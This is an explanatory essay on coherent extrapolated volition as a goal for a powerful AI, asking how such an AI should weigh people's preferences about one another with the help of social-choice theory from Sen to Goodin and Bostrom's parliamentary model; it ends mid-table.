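# Coherent extrapolated volition and each person's say over preferences about her

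## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and what it means for a preference to be about someone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an extremely capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI with this goal would start from what the humans alive today say they want, but act on what they would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought further and understood themselves better.

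Some of what people want concerns other people. Parents want their children to do well, neighbours want each other to be quiet, and a few people want their enemies to suffer. An AI that acts on humanity's wishes will act on some of these too, so the people they concern have an interest in which ones it acts on.

### Extrapolating one person

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's fullest account of the idea, on the online reference Arbital, explains extrapolation with a refrigerator. Someone asks a friend to fetch him orange juice. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that, because the person would have asked for it had he known what was in the refrigerator. The friend took a mental model of how the person decides, added one fact to it, and used it to work out what he would ask for. In another version, the orange juice is there but somebody has poisoned it,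 so handing it over would grant the person's request without helping him.

Besides correcting for missing facts, the AI in Arbital's account also estimates what a person would want after considering more arguments and understanding himself better. A man bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. A woman who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes her motive is kindness, might change her mind if she saw a printout of her own emotions and found mostly bitterness towards people who wear them.

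Extrapolation can remove hostile wishes, as in Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization, and his real motive is hatred. Fred also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. That hope would grow stronger over the years, and the later Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, where "distance" means how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He also uses "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what the person would come to want, and "muddle" for cases where the person's wishes contradict each other.

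But the wish to kill goes away because of Fred's own ideal of himself. Someone who had heard every fact and argument and still thought Steve deserved to suffer would keep the wish. Nobody knows how many people are like that.

### From one person to billions

Now suppose two people ask for juice and the friend can carry only one kind. Arbital recommends a kind they both like, if there is one. If there isn't, the friend should find a kind that one of them likes and the other can tolerate, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide who gets their preference. The lemonade example didn't need a coin flip.

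A single person's conflicting preferences might also seem to need a coin toss, but the AI can go back to that person. Arbital has the example of a man who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so that his preferences run in a circle. The AI can offer him all three toppings at once, or work out what he would want done about the circle once he understood that he had one. Yudkowsky does grant that one person's preferences can be incoherent. He remarks in a shorter entry, also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that an AI working from one extrapolated human should still act only on the coherent parts.

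That doesn't work with two people. Ann may think a coin toss should settle the matter while Steve thinks the thirstier person should win, and extrapolating each of them further may only make their conflicting opinions better informed. Thomas Cederborg, the main critic of CEV on this issue, and co-author Chi argue in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024) that the phrase "what we want to achieve" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to handle disagreement among people who also disagree about how to handle disagreement. At least at the start, that specification has to come from outside the group whose wishes it combines, and different specifications lead to very different worlds.

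Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to leave less disagreement than one might fear. Some quarrels rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, and the extrapolated people would have "grown up farther together", influencing one another. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel, since each side in a feud opposes what the other wants, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This is plausible for two evenly matched enemies, but less reassuring for a small group that a large one dislikes, because much of the large group's hostility would remain after the cancelling.

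According to Arbital, the AI should leave a matter alone where disagreement remains. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop them from being turned into paperclips (the stock example of what a machine with a worthless goal might do), so it does that, but it doesn't interfere with pizza toppings. Leaving toppings alone harms nobody, but if the AI stays out of a quarrel between two people, the stronger one wins.

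### What CEV is for

CEV is an alignment target, meaning the goal that an AI project is trying to give its AI, whether or not it succeeds. Arbital recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to complicated goals, and advises against it for a first system. An AI pursuing CEV would act on its own and without a fixed end point, which makes it harder to make safe than one that carries out limited tasks. The goal also refers back to itself, since part of what people want is a say in how the AI works out what they want. Phrases like "know more" are also hard to specify. Arbital proposes that the first powerful AI be a limited one that does some fairly simple job to remove the immediate danger, and that CEV be what everyone has agreed to try next.

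Much of the appeal of coherent extrapolated volition is that people with opposed moral views might agree in advance to extrapolate everyone's wishes. Arbital compares them to two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept the other's number or a compromise halfway, but they could agree to build a machine to evaluate the evidence. The analogy is weak because the electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, whereas Arbital concedes that two people's wishes may well still differ after extrapolation.

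Some readers doubt that any of this needs to be worked out now. In the comments under Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), one objector argued that nobody is likely to give the first real general AIs a goal like CEV, since an AI that follows instructions is easier to build and its builders would rather it serve their own ends than everyone's. Cederborg answered that the classic plan for CEV already begins with a limited AI, so building an obedient one first is a step in that plan and doesn't rule out CEV later. This answer is sound, but it shows only that the question could come up later.

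Nobody has built an AI with CEV, or any of its rivals, as its goal, so the way to examine an alignment target is to suppose that a project hits it exactly and ask what would happen. The evidence on every side consists of arguments and worked cases, not tests of working systems. Yudkowsky was wary of this kind of speculation. In 2004 he announced that anyone who wanted to argue on his mailing list about what CEV would produce must first donate to his institute, at a rate of $10 for 48 hours, although people could point out problems for free.

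### Three people and a plot of land

Arguments about combining wishes use a few terms from economics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. An aggregation procedure is a rule that turns many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. Suppose Ann, Steve and Carol share a plot of land, and an AI must choose what to do with it.

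| | Ann | Steve | Carol | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it empty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Plant a garden | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Build a workshop | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

If the AI goes by majority vote, the workshop wins, since Steve and Carol both like it best. If it adds up the numbers, the garden wins. The same preferences lead to different outcomes depending on how the AI aggregates them.

Adding utilities also requires first deciding how to put different people on one scale, and that decision can determine the result. If we multiply all of Steve's and Carol's numbers by ten, each of them still ranks the options in the same order and by the same proportions, so their preferences haven't changed, but the garden now scores 69 and the workshop 81.

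A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, by each person's own preferences. Going from the empty plot to the garden is one, because all three gain. Going from the garden to the workshop isn't, because Ann loses, and going back isn't either, because Steve and Carol lose. This test rules out the empty plot but doesn't settle the choice between the garden and the workshop, which the three are likely to fight over.

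Because a Pareto improvement is judged by each person's own preferences, one person's preferences about another can stop a change from counting as one. Suppose a free treatment would cure Steve's bad back. Steve gains and Carol doesn't mind either way, but Ann wants Steve to suffer, so she counts the cure as a loss. The cure is then not a Pareto improvement, even though it changes nothing in Ann's own life, and an AI that made only Pareto improvements would in effect let Ann veto it.

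All this is a simplification, since human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, as Yudkowsky himself remarks. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) deliberately assumes that the AI extrapolates everyone perfectly and captures the results in utility functions without error, so that any remaining problem must come from how the AI combines them.

### Wishes about Steve

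A preference about a person is a preference, held by anyone, over what happens to that person or what she is like. One rough test is to imagine two worlds that differ only in some fact about Steve. If Ann cares which of them comes about, she has a preference about Steve. Here are five things she might want:

1. Ann wants Steve to be healthy.
2. Ann wants Steve punished.
3. Ann wants Steve to give up a habit.
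4. Ann wants to live near Steve.
5. Ann wants a world without some practice that Steve happens to follow.

Ann's wishes for Steve's health and for his punishment are both plainly about him. The first is friendly. The second is hostile if she sincerely wants him to fare badly and isn't merely threatening him to get something else. Her wish that he give up a habit is also about him, but whether it is friendly depends on why she has it. She may want him to stop smoking for the sake of his lungs, or to stop humming because it annoys her.

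Ann's wish to live near Steve is harder to classify. The AI could grant it by moving either of them next door to the other. If Ann stays where she is, she cares where Steve lives, so by the test her preference is about Steve. If Steve stays where he is, it looks like an ordinary wish about where Ann herself lives. If Steve can't stand her, having her as a neighbour is certainly something that happens to him. But treating the wish as about Steve, and giving him the last word on it, would give him some control over where Ann may live.

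The test does worse in practice, because it counts a great many wishes about how the world should be as wishes about somebody. Suppose Ann, the woman who wants to outlaw green shoes, has never heard of Steve, who wears them. If she objects only because the dye gets into the river, the test sensibly treats her wish as being about the river, since she is indifferent between two worlds that have the same river and differ only in Steve's shoes. If she objects to the shoes themselves, she prefers the world where Steve doesn't wear them, so the test treats her wish as a preference about Steve and everyone else who might wear them. Such wishes aren't rare. A reader's comment under the Arbital entry points out that many people have preferences about what happens in the world beyond their own lives.

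The obvious repair, counting only wishes that mention Steve by name, would miss too many wishes about him. Ann could wish misery on everyone who lives at Steve's address without naming him. The repair would also miss the case that started the dispute, since the fanatics in Cederborg's thought experiment want to hurt heretics as a class and needn't know who any of them are. Cederborg speaks of preferences that "refer to" a person but offers no test for which ones do. It is not clear where to draw a workable line between a test that covers nearly everything and one that covers too little.

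Even if the line is left vague, the clear cases raise the question of who decides which wishes about Steve the AI takes on. Cederborg says that under CEV billions of people decide this, as they decide everything else. If everyone's wishes have equal weight, Steve has one share in billions of the decision whether to count other people's wish to punish him, the same share he has in the decision about anyone else's punishment. He needn't always lose, because an aggregation procedure can take account of how strongly people care. The parliamentary version of CEV does this by having imagined delegates bargain on each person's behalf. Cederborg thinks that version makes matters worse, and proposes that the AI ignore some preferences about a person unless she approves of counting them. Everyone would have to get any such power on the same terms, or Steve would be getting special treatment. Ann would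 therefore have it too, and she and Steve would still have to settle who lives next door to whom.

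## 1970 to 1986: theories of each person's say over her own affairs

Economists and philosophers argued about how to treat people's wishes about one another long before anyone proposed CEV. They were thinking about governments and voters, but they faced much the same formal problem of what an aggregation procedure should do with preferences about Steve. Some of them gave Steve the final say over certain matters. Others ignored part of what people want and added up the rest, without giving anyone the final say.

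### Sen's theorem

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen began from a common complaint about majority voting. If you want pink walls at home and most people want them white, you lose the vote, and it seems that you shouldn't. Sen showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting, because any aggregation procedure that protects even a little privacy can conflict with what everybody wants.

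In Sen's framework, people rank *social states*, which are complete descriptions of society, down to the colour of each person's walls. A *social decision function* takes everyone's ranking and returns a ranking for society in which any finite set of options has at least one best member, meaning that society ranks no other option in the set above it. Society's ranking therefore can't run in a circle. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 used a stronger requirement, that society's ranking be transitive throughout, ties included. Sen proved an impossibility using only the weaker requirement.

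Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set of lecture slides that borrows Sen's title, states the three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an answer for every logically possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every single person prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Minimal liberalism.** There are at least two people who each have a pair of options over which they are *decisive*: society ranks that pair the way that person does, whatever everyone else thinks.

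The last condition covers only two people and one pair of options each, far less than anyone who cares about liberty would ask for. The proof still works if each of the two can enforce their preference in only one direction.

Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd man. The prude would like nobody to read it, but if somebody must, he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would get more enjoyment from the thought of the prude having to read it.

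| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | prude reads | lewd man reads |
| Lewd man | prude reads | lewd man reads | nobody reads |

1. Compare the prude reading with nobody reading. The only difference is what the prude does with his evening, so his preference decides. Nobody reading ranks above the prude reading.
2. Compare the lewd man reading with nobody reading. This is the lewd man's business and he wants the book. The lewd man reading ranks above nobody reading.
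3. Compare the prude reading with the lewd man reading. Both men prefer that the prude read it, so by weak Pareto the prude reading ranks above the lewd man reading.

Under these conditions, society ranks the lewd man reading above nobody reading, nobody reading above the prude reading, and the prude reading above the lewd man reading. Whichever option we choose, society ranks another above it.

The general proof goes the same way. Let the first person be decisive for x over y and the second for z over w. If the two pairs are the same, the rule contradicts itself when the two people disagree. If the pairs share one option, we get a circle of three, as with the book. If all four options are different, suppose the first person ranks them w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right puts x above y, and both people prefer y to z. The second person's right puts z above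 w, and both prefer w to x, which closes a circle of four.

Neither man's ranking is circular. The circle arises because each condition applies to one pair at a time, and for a pair that belongs to one person, only that person's preference counts.

### Ways around the theorem

One could give up on a ranking for society and specify only what to choose from each set of options. Geist shows how this might work with the book. We choose nobody reading it over the prude reading it, the lewd man reading it over nobody reading it, and the prude reading it when all three options are available. These choices satisfy the conditions, but only because the conditions apply just to pairs of options. If we also require that the rule never choose an option when the set contains another that everyone prefers, or one that the person whose business it is prefers, then it can't choose any of the three.

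Another way is to deny that people would have such preferences. In *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), Julian Blau observed that both men in the example meddle. The prude cares more about keeping the lewd man from the book than about avoiding it himself, since he ranks his own reading between the other two options. The lewd man cares more about making the prude read it than about reading it himself. With two people, the conflict arises only if both meddle. But Geist finds it hard to justify a rule that works only when nobody is like this, because the example is so small and ordinary. Yudkowsky similarly hopes that extrapolating wiser versions of people will dissolve most hostility, and Blau's result suggests that this needn't succeed completely to be useful. However, Blau's solution doesn't carry over neatly to three or more people.

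Sen ended his paper by suggesting that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices. In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976) he turned this into a theorem. A person may have a preference and not want it to count. The lewd man may be delighted by the idea of the prude reading Lawrence and still think it's none of his business, so he wants the rule to use only the part of his ranking that fits with other people's rights. Sen showed that one such person is enough to remove the conflict, because unanimity then no longer conflicts with anyone's right. Each person decides which of his own preferences to withdraw, and the person they are about has no say. If nobody withdraws any, the circle remains.

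### Gibbard's shirts and the right to waive

The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), found that personal rights can conflict with each other even without the Pareto condition. He gave each person slightly broader rights than Sen did, making her decisive over every pair of social states that differ only in her own affairs, rather than just one.

Suppose Steve and Ann each choose between a white and a blue shirt. Steve wants to match Ann, and Ann wants to differ from Steve. Geist gives full rankings for a case like this, taken from Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura's *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992):

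| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve | both white | both blue | Steve blue, Ann white | Steve white, Ann blue |
| Ann | Steve blue, Ann white | Steve white, Ann blue | both white | both blue |

If Ann wears white, Steve's right puts "both white" above "Steve blue, Ann white". If Steve wears blue, Ann's right puts "Steve blue, Ann white" above "both blue". If Ann wears blue, Steve's right puts "both blue" above "Steve white, Ann blue". If Steve wears white, Ann's right puts "Steve white, Ann blue" above "both white", which completes a cycle. Each of the four outcomes is therefore ruled out by either Steve's or Ann's right over their own shirt.

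This happens because each person wants something that depends on what the other does. It can happen even when neither is spiteful or has strong feelings about the other's clothes. Ann and Steve had the same trouble choosing where to live.

Gibbard's first repair was to let a right apply only when the person's preference is unconditional, as when she wants the white shirt whatever others wear. Steve and Ann have no unconditional preferences about shirts, so neither has a right that could conflict with the other's. This makes personal rights consistent with one another, but they still conflict with Pareto. For example, the prude and the lewd man might each have a copy of the book and decide separately whether to read it. Whatever the other does, the prude may prefer not to read and the lewd man may prefer to read. Respecting both rights then means that only the lewd man reads, though both men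 may prefer that only the prude does.

Gibbard therefore let people waive their rights. Suppose the prude insists on his right not to read the book. The lewd man can then use his own right to read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least. Because the prude would have done better not to insist, Gibbard's rule treats his right as waived. The other two comparisons remain, so the prude reads the book, which both men prefer to the lewd man reading it. In general, the rule waives a person's right when using it could lead, through a chain of moves that are each unanimous or within someone else's rights, to an outcome she likes no better than the one she was trying to prevent. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality — Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes the result as a libertarian claim that is consistent with the other conditions.

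Gibbard keeps all preferences, friendly or hostile, but allows a person's right to the last word over her own affairs to be waived. A strong point in favor of his rule is that someone who cares only about her own affairs never has a right waived, since other people's use of their rights doesn't affect those affairs and she agrees to every unanimous move.

His own example makes waiving look natural. Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge. Edwin would like to stay single but would marry Angelina to keep her from marrying the judge. Edwin's ranking has the same form as the prude's, and if he gives up being single and proposes, nobody would say he had lost a freedom.

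But Edwin makes a proposal himself, whereas nobody asks the prude whether he wants to waive his right. The rule infers from the rankings that he would be better off waiving it, and then treats him as if he had. Sen objected that the prude might refuse on principle to read the book himself in order to control what another man reads. If we instead wait for the two men to make a bargain, someone has to check that the prude is really reading the book and stop the lewd man from opening a copy later. Sen thought such policing was a worse threat to liberty than the inefficiency it removed. Jerry Kelly, in *Rights Exercising and a Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1976), found a more technical weakness. The chain of events that a person waives her right to avoid may depend on other people using rights that they have also waived, so she can give up her right to avoid a danger that did not exist.

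### Rights as choices

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that a right lets its holder fix one feature of the world, such as the colour of her walls, and that any collective choice is made among the remaining possibilities. He thought Sen was wrong to treat a right as a ranking of two complete descriptions of society. The economist Kotaro Suzumura credits Nozick's remark as the origin of a family of theories that describe rights as the moves open to players in a game.

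Suppose neither Ann nor Steve knows which shirt the other will wear, and both choose cautiously to avoid their worst outcome. Steve wears blue, because wearing white risks his fourth-ranked outcome and wearing blue risks only his third. Ann reasons the same way and wears white. Both chose their own shirts freely, but Steve would have preferred that they both wear white. That outcome differs from the actual one only in his own shirt, so if he is decisive over the pair, the result counts as a violation of his liberty. Gaertner and his co-authors concluded that decisiveness over pairs is a poor account of what having a right means.

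This argument is persuasive for choices like which shirt to wear. But Sen had replied to an earlier form of it, in *Liberty as Control* (1982), that people's liberty can also depend on what others do for them. If a doctor must treat an unconscious man and knows which treatment he would have picked, she respects his liberty by giving him that one, even though he makes no choice himself. An AI with CEV as its goal would often be in the doctor's position, since it needn't wait for people to choose. It could also leave people to choose for themselves, but someone would still have to say which features of the world are each person's to decide.

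### Dworkin and double counting

Sen and Gibbard worked with rankings and asked which comparisons each person controls. The other approach starts from the utilitarian view that the best policy is the one that satisfies people's preferences most in total. Its central question is which preferences should count toward that total.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin divided preferences into two kinds in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A *personal* preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, while an *external* preference is about their assignment to other people. A theatregoer who votes for a new theatre expresses a personal preference. Someone who never swims but wants the town to build a swimming pool because he admires athletes expresses an external one.

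Suppose a town is choosing between a pool and a theatre. Three people would use the pool, four would use the theatre, and two non-swimmers want the pool because they admire swimmers. The theatre wins by four to three if only personal preferences count, but the pool wins by five to four if the admirers count too. Dworkin says this counts the swimmers twice, once for their own preference and again for other people's preference that they get what they want. He is more worried about contempt than about admiration. If many people would rather a scarce medicine went to a white patient than to a black patient who needs it more, and the total includes this preference, then how well the black patient does depends on how little others think of him. Including such preferences doesn't treat people as equals, although equality was what made utilitarianism attractive.

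Dworkin therefore dropped every external preference, friendly or hostile, sorting preferences only by what they were for. Neither the person who held a preference nor the person it was about had any say in this. Dworkin doubted that anyone could do the sorting in real politics, because a vote doesn't show which part of it was external. He proposed giving people rights against the majority on questions that external preferences would probably have decided. Judges and constitutions would then protect people without having to work out which preferences lay behind each vote.

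H. L. A. Hart objected in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that no preference is counted twice. Nine people live in the town and each has one vote. If we ignore the two admirers' preferences about the town, we instead fail to treat the admirers as equals. Hart's arithmetic is right, but Dworkin answered in *Do We Have a Right to Pornography?* (1981) that the objection misses the real difficulty. Suppose many people love a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count for twice as much as anyone else's. A utilitarian who denies that Sarah is worth two other people can't then give her double weight because others want her to have it, since that would give her special treatment under a theory that is supposed to give none. The reply works well for preferences about how much someone should matter, but it is less clear that it covers the preference of a non-swimmer who simply likes the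 idea of a pool.

The most common complaint about Dworkin is that he excludes altruism along with prejudice, so a mother's wish for her son to recover doesn't count. The usual reply is that the son's own wish to recover still counts, as does whatever the mother would lose if he died, and that excluding her wish removes only the advantage a boy with a large family would have over a boy with nobody. It is reasonable to remove that advantage. But the reply fails for anyone who can't yet have preferences of their own, such as an infant, unless the theory counts infants' interests directly as well as what people want.

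Dworkin's rule also conflicts with the Pareto principle in Sen's example. If we drop the external preferences of the prude and the lewd man, only the lewd man wants to read the book, so he gets it and the circle of preferences disappears. Yet when all their preferences are counted, both men would rather the prude had it. The rule can therefore choose an outcome that everybody likes less than some alternative. A defender can say that the two men agree only because each wants to run the other's life. But then he has given up Pareto as ordinarily understood, and he has difficulty even explaining why. Geist notes that a rule that uses only rankings is no longer enough once we examine people's reasons, and that the evidence for those reasons is indirect. The prude may be nosy, or he may honestly fear what the lewd man will do after reading the book.

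### Harsanyi's antisocial preferences

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, wanted to keep counting altruistic preferences. His essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* first appeared in 1977, and Sen and Williams reprinted it in *Utilitarianism and beyond* in 1982. Harsanyi argues that social utility should depend on people's *true* preferences rather than the ones they show. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. This is close to extrapolation as Yudkowsky later described it, though the similarity alone doesn't show that Harsanyi influenced him.

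Harsanyi allowed that some sadistic, envious, resentful or malicious preferences might survive the correction and count as true preferences, but he excluded them from social utility altogether. He kept the person who has them in the moral community but excluded the hostile part of her personality. His reason was that our moral duties to one another rest on general goodwill. Goodwill towards Ann gives me a reason to help her get what she wants, but it can't give me a duty to help her hurt Steve out of spite.

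The exclusions lead to different results in the following case. Steve and Carol both need the only dose of a drug, and Steve needs it slightly more. Ann hates Steve, and Carol has a devoted brother, Bob.

| | Steve gets the drug | Carol gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Steve's own gain | 6 | 0 |
| Carol's own gain | 0 | 5 |
| Ann's malice towards Steve | −4 | 0 |
| Bob's wish that Carol recover | 0 | 3 |
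| Total, counting everything | 2 | 8 |
| Total without malice (Harsanyi) | 6 | 8 |
| Total without external preferences (Dworkin) | 6 | 5 |

If every preference counts, Carol easily gets the drug. Harsanyi's exclusion stops Ann's preference from counting against Steve, but Carol still gets the drug because she has a brother who loves her and Steve has no such brother. Steve's greater need decides who gets the drug only on Dworkin's version. Harsanyi eventually adopted this view, and in *Game and Decision Theoretic Models in Ethics* (1992) he proposed excluding all external preferences, including benevolent ones.

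R. M. Hare, another utilitarian, would not have excluded any preferences. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he relied on the victim suffering far more than his enemies gain, in the world as it is. That is often true of one enemy, but a large enough crowd can gain more in total than the victim loses. If torture harms Steve by 1,000 units and benefits each spectator by 1, then 1,001 spectators are enough to justify it. Harsanyi's exclusion avoids this problem however large the crowd is.

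Somebody still has to decide what counts as malice. Harsanyi leaves this to the moral theorist, not to Ann or Steve. Ann might say that she feels no spite and only thinks Steve deserves to suffer for what he did. Envy raises the same problem, because a man who resents his neighbour's fortune may be petty or may have a fair complaint about how the neighbour came by it. Better information about people won't always settle the question, since a motive can be both petty and fair. Suppose one of Ann's four points comes from the fear that Steve, once healthy, will take up the drums again. That point is about her own peace and quiet, so it still counts. Steve's total falls to 5, and on Dworkin's rule he and Carol now tie. We couldn't work this out just from knowing exactly how much Ann dislikes the outcome. We would also need to know how much of her dislike comes from each motive, and some feelings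 may not divide this way.

Benevolent preferences can also override a person's choices about his own life. In the book example, Harsanyi would exclude the lewd man's delight at the prude's discomfort, but he might keep the prude's sincere worry about the lewd man's character. Enough worried prudes would then keep the book from the lewd man for his own good. Neither exclusion removes ordinary selfish preferences either. If a thousand people want a road through Steve's garden because it would shorten their drive, their preferences are personal and not malicious, so they all count, and he may lose the garden.

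### Goodin's laundry

When the political theorist Robert Goodin published *Laundering Preferences* in 1986, the usual way to protect people from nasty majorities was to leave preferences alone and use rights to restrict the results of aggregating them. Goodin argued for also excluding some preferences before aggregation. The essay later became a chapter of his book *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, which also has a chapter on the principle that each person is the best judge of her own interests.

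The case for filtering inputs is that rights protect people only against the harms that someone thought to list. If the law forbids hurting Steve but Ann's malice towards him still counts, her malice can change where the rubbish dump goes or whose street gets repaired last. Filtering out her malice prevents it from doing harm in any of these ways.

Goodin's more original point is that laundering can follow a person's own wishes, because people have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that he didn't, and a man may be ashamed of his own prejudice. Ignoring that prejudice does what the man himself wants, whereas an official who strikes out a preference because he disapproves of it overrides the person. Goodin adds that people launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public, because a town meeting won't accept "I can't stand him" as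 an argument. He also argues that we count people's preferences out of respect for people, and that this same respect gives us grounds for ignoring preferences that degrade somebody.

Goodin's filters let friendly preferences through, since few people are ashamed of wishing others well and they can say so in public. The filters work less well on the preferences that Steve has most reason to fear. Laundering easily removes the hatred of Yudkowsky's Fred, because Fred would disown it, but a man who is proud of his hatred would not. He may only learn from public debate to talk about deterrence, just as the woman in Arbital's example talks about kindness while she tries to ban green shoes. An AI that could read motives wouldn't be deceived, but it would still need a justification for ignoring a hatred that the man endorses.

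Only the argument from respect supplies one, and it moves the decision from the hater to whoever judges what is degrading. Steve's opinion plays no part, even though he might not mind being the butt of a joke that Goodin's officials find demeaning, or might strongly object to a kindness that passes every filter. Under Cederborg's 2023 rule, his approval would sometimes matter.

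## 2004 to 2021: what CEV and its parliamentary version gave the individual

In the original 2004 version of CEV, the AI leaves out any desire that a person wouldn't want included in his volition. This is its one filter of the kind Goodin recommended. Yudkowsky otherwise counted hostile and friendly wishes alike and gave nobody the final say over her own affairs. He instead protected people by making the AI slow to act.

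### Blocking and demanding

Yudkowsky used "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong disagreement to offset it. Coherence rises as more people agree and falls as more people actively disagree. A wish counts for more if the person feels it strongly or has a settled philosophy behind it, and for less if it is muddled or hard to predict. Coherence is not a majority vote, so in Yudkowsky's example a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

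Yudkowsky added that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence". The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no'". Distance and spread would also weaken a call for action faster than they weaken a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't now understand. He thought this might be a poor reason for the AI to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found this asymmetry similar to his own proposal for safe AI, which gives unhappiness more weight than happiness when combining people's feelings. He also thought that humanity's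 extrapolated wishes would probably fail to converge on anything.

Now suppose that 60% of people find Steve's character unpleasant and want the AI to give him a different one, while Steve objects as strongly as anyone can. Because the AI would have to act to change him, his opponents need more agreement than his defenders. But Steve is only one objector. If the strengths of preferences simply add up, each objector has to count six times as much as each supporter for 10% of humanity to offset 60%. For Steve to offset 60% of 8 billion people alone, he would have to count 4.8 billion times as much.

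The rule helps Steve if enough other people object too, as plenty probably would, perhaps because they dislike the idea of an AI changing anyone against his will. He is then safe because of what they want, for as long as they want it.

Yudkowsky's rule requires less agreement for the AI to prevent something than to cause it, and this can also work against Steve. If people only want the AI to stop him from humming, they are asking it to prevent something, so the lower requirement applies. The rule treats stopping Steve from doing as he likes the same as stopping others from interfering with him.

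Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky withdrew most of this. He now saw CEV as an "initial dynamic", the process an AI starts with, whose main job is to work out what humanity would want to replace it with. If blocking is easy, bad rules chosen by the programmers may be too hard to remove, so he wanted a side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the whole process without compromising. He moved the rules about coherence to a list of things humanity might choose later, and said the initial dynamic could include them only if they didn't get in the way of better ones.

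### Why not give each person her own wish?

Yudkowsky also considered an AI that extrapolates each person separately and gives each one her own wish. He thought this might make sense as a final arrangement but not as a first one, because the programmers would have to decide, permanently and on the first try, who counts as an individual and how one individual's wishes affect another's. A collective process could later turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse.

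Yudkowsky's hardest case was infants. The extrapolated wishes of a six-month-old might not include growing into a human adult, since that plan is the parents'. He expected most people to want the infant to grow up anyway, and he didn't want to rule out their wish in advance. He also thought that people sometimes affecting each other without consent is a deep part of human life, and that anyone who removed it completely might lose more than they expected.

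Christian Rovner, a reader, told Yudkowsky he was uncomfortable with how far CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered that he wanted minorities to have this power over themselves, not over him. Yudkowsky replied that this would build the individual version into the structure from the beginning. He refused to write a bill of rights into CEV because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add its own bill of rights at the next stage. Until then, the safeguard would be a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but couldn't edit the outcome.

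The argument about whether collective and individual processes can turn into each other is a good reason for caution on behalf of humanity as a whole, but it is much weaker for a person whom most others want to change. A collective process becomes an individual one only if enough people agree, and those are the people she needs protection from. Some collective decisions are also irreversible. Yudkowsky describes as "a real possibility" a case in which 80% of people turn out to be selfish and make sure that the other 20% grow up selfish too, which would leave nobody who wanted to undo the decision.

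### Bostrom's parliament

The parliamentary version of CEV began as an answer to a different problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to know what a person should do when he can't tell which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about work with his colleague Toby Ord, suggests imagining a parliament that works as follows:

1. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. If he gives 90% to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, there are 90 egoist delegates and 10 utilitarian ones.
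2. The delegates bargain. They can offer support on one issue in return for support on another.
3. They vote, believing that a lottery will choose the winner and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes.
4. There is no lottery. The person does whatever got the most votes.

The false belief in step 3 gives the minority something to bargain with. If the delegates knew that the largest number of votes wins, the 90 egoists would win every time and have no reason to bargain with the other ten. Because they believe in the lottery, they see a 10% chance that the utilitarians get everything they want, and they will give something up to avoid it. In Bostrom's example, the person might end up donating part of his income to research on existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) and otherwise living selfishly.

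Holding a real lottery would give the minority the same bargaining power, but an option that hardly anyone supports would sometimes win, which Bostrom wanted to avoid. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), the first formal presentation of the idea, points out that members of a real parliament would notice the deception, at least over time. The delegates here are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

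The plot of land that Ann, Steve and Carol share shows how this works with people. Suppose each of them has one delegate, and someone suggests a new option, a garden with a small workshop in the corner.

| | Ann | Steve | Carol |
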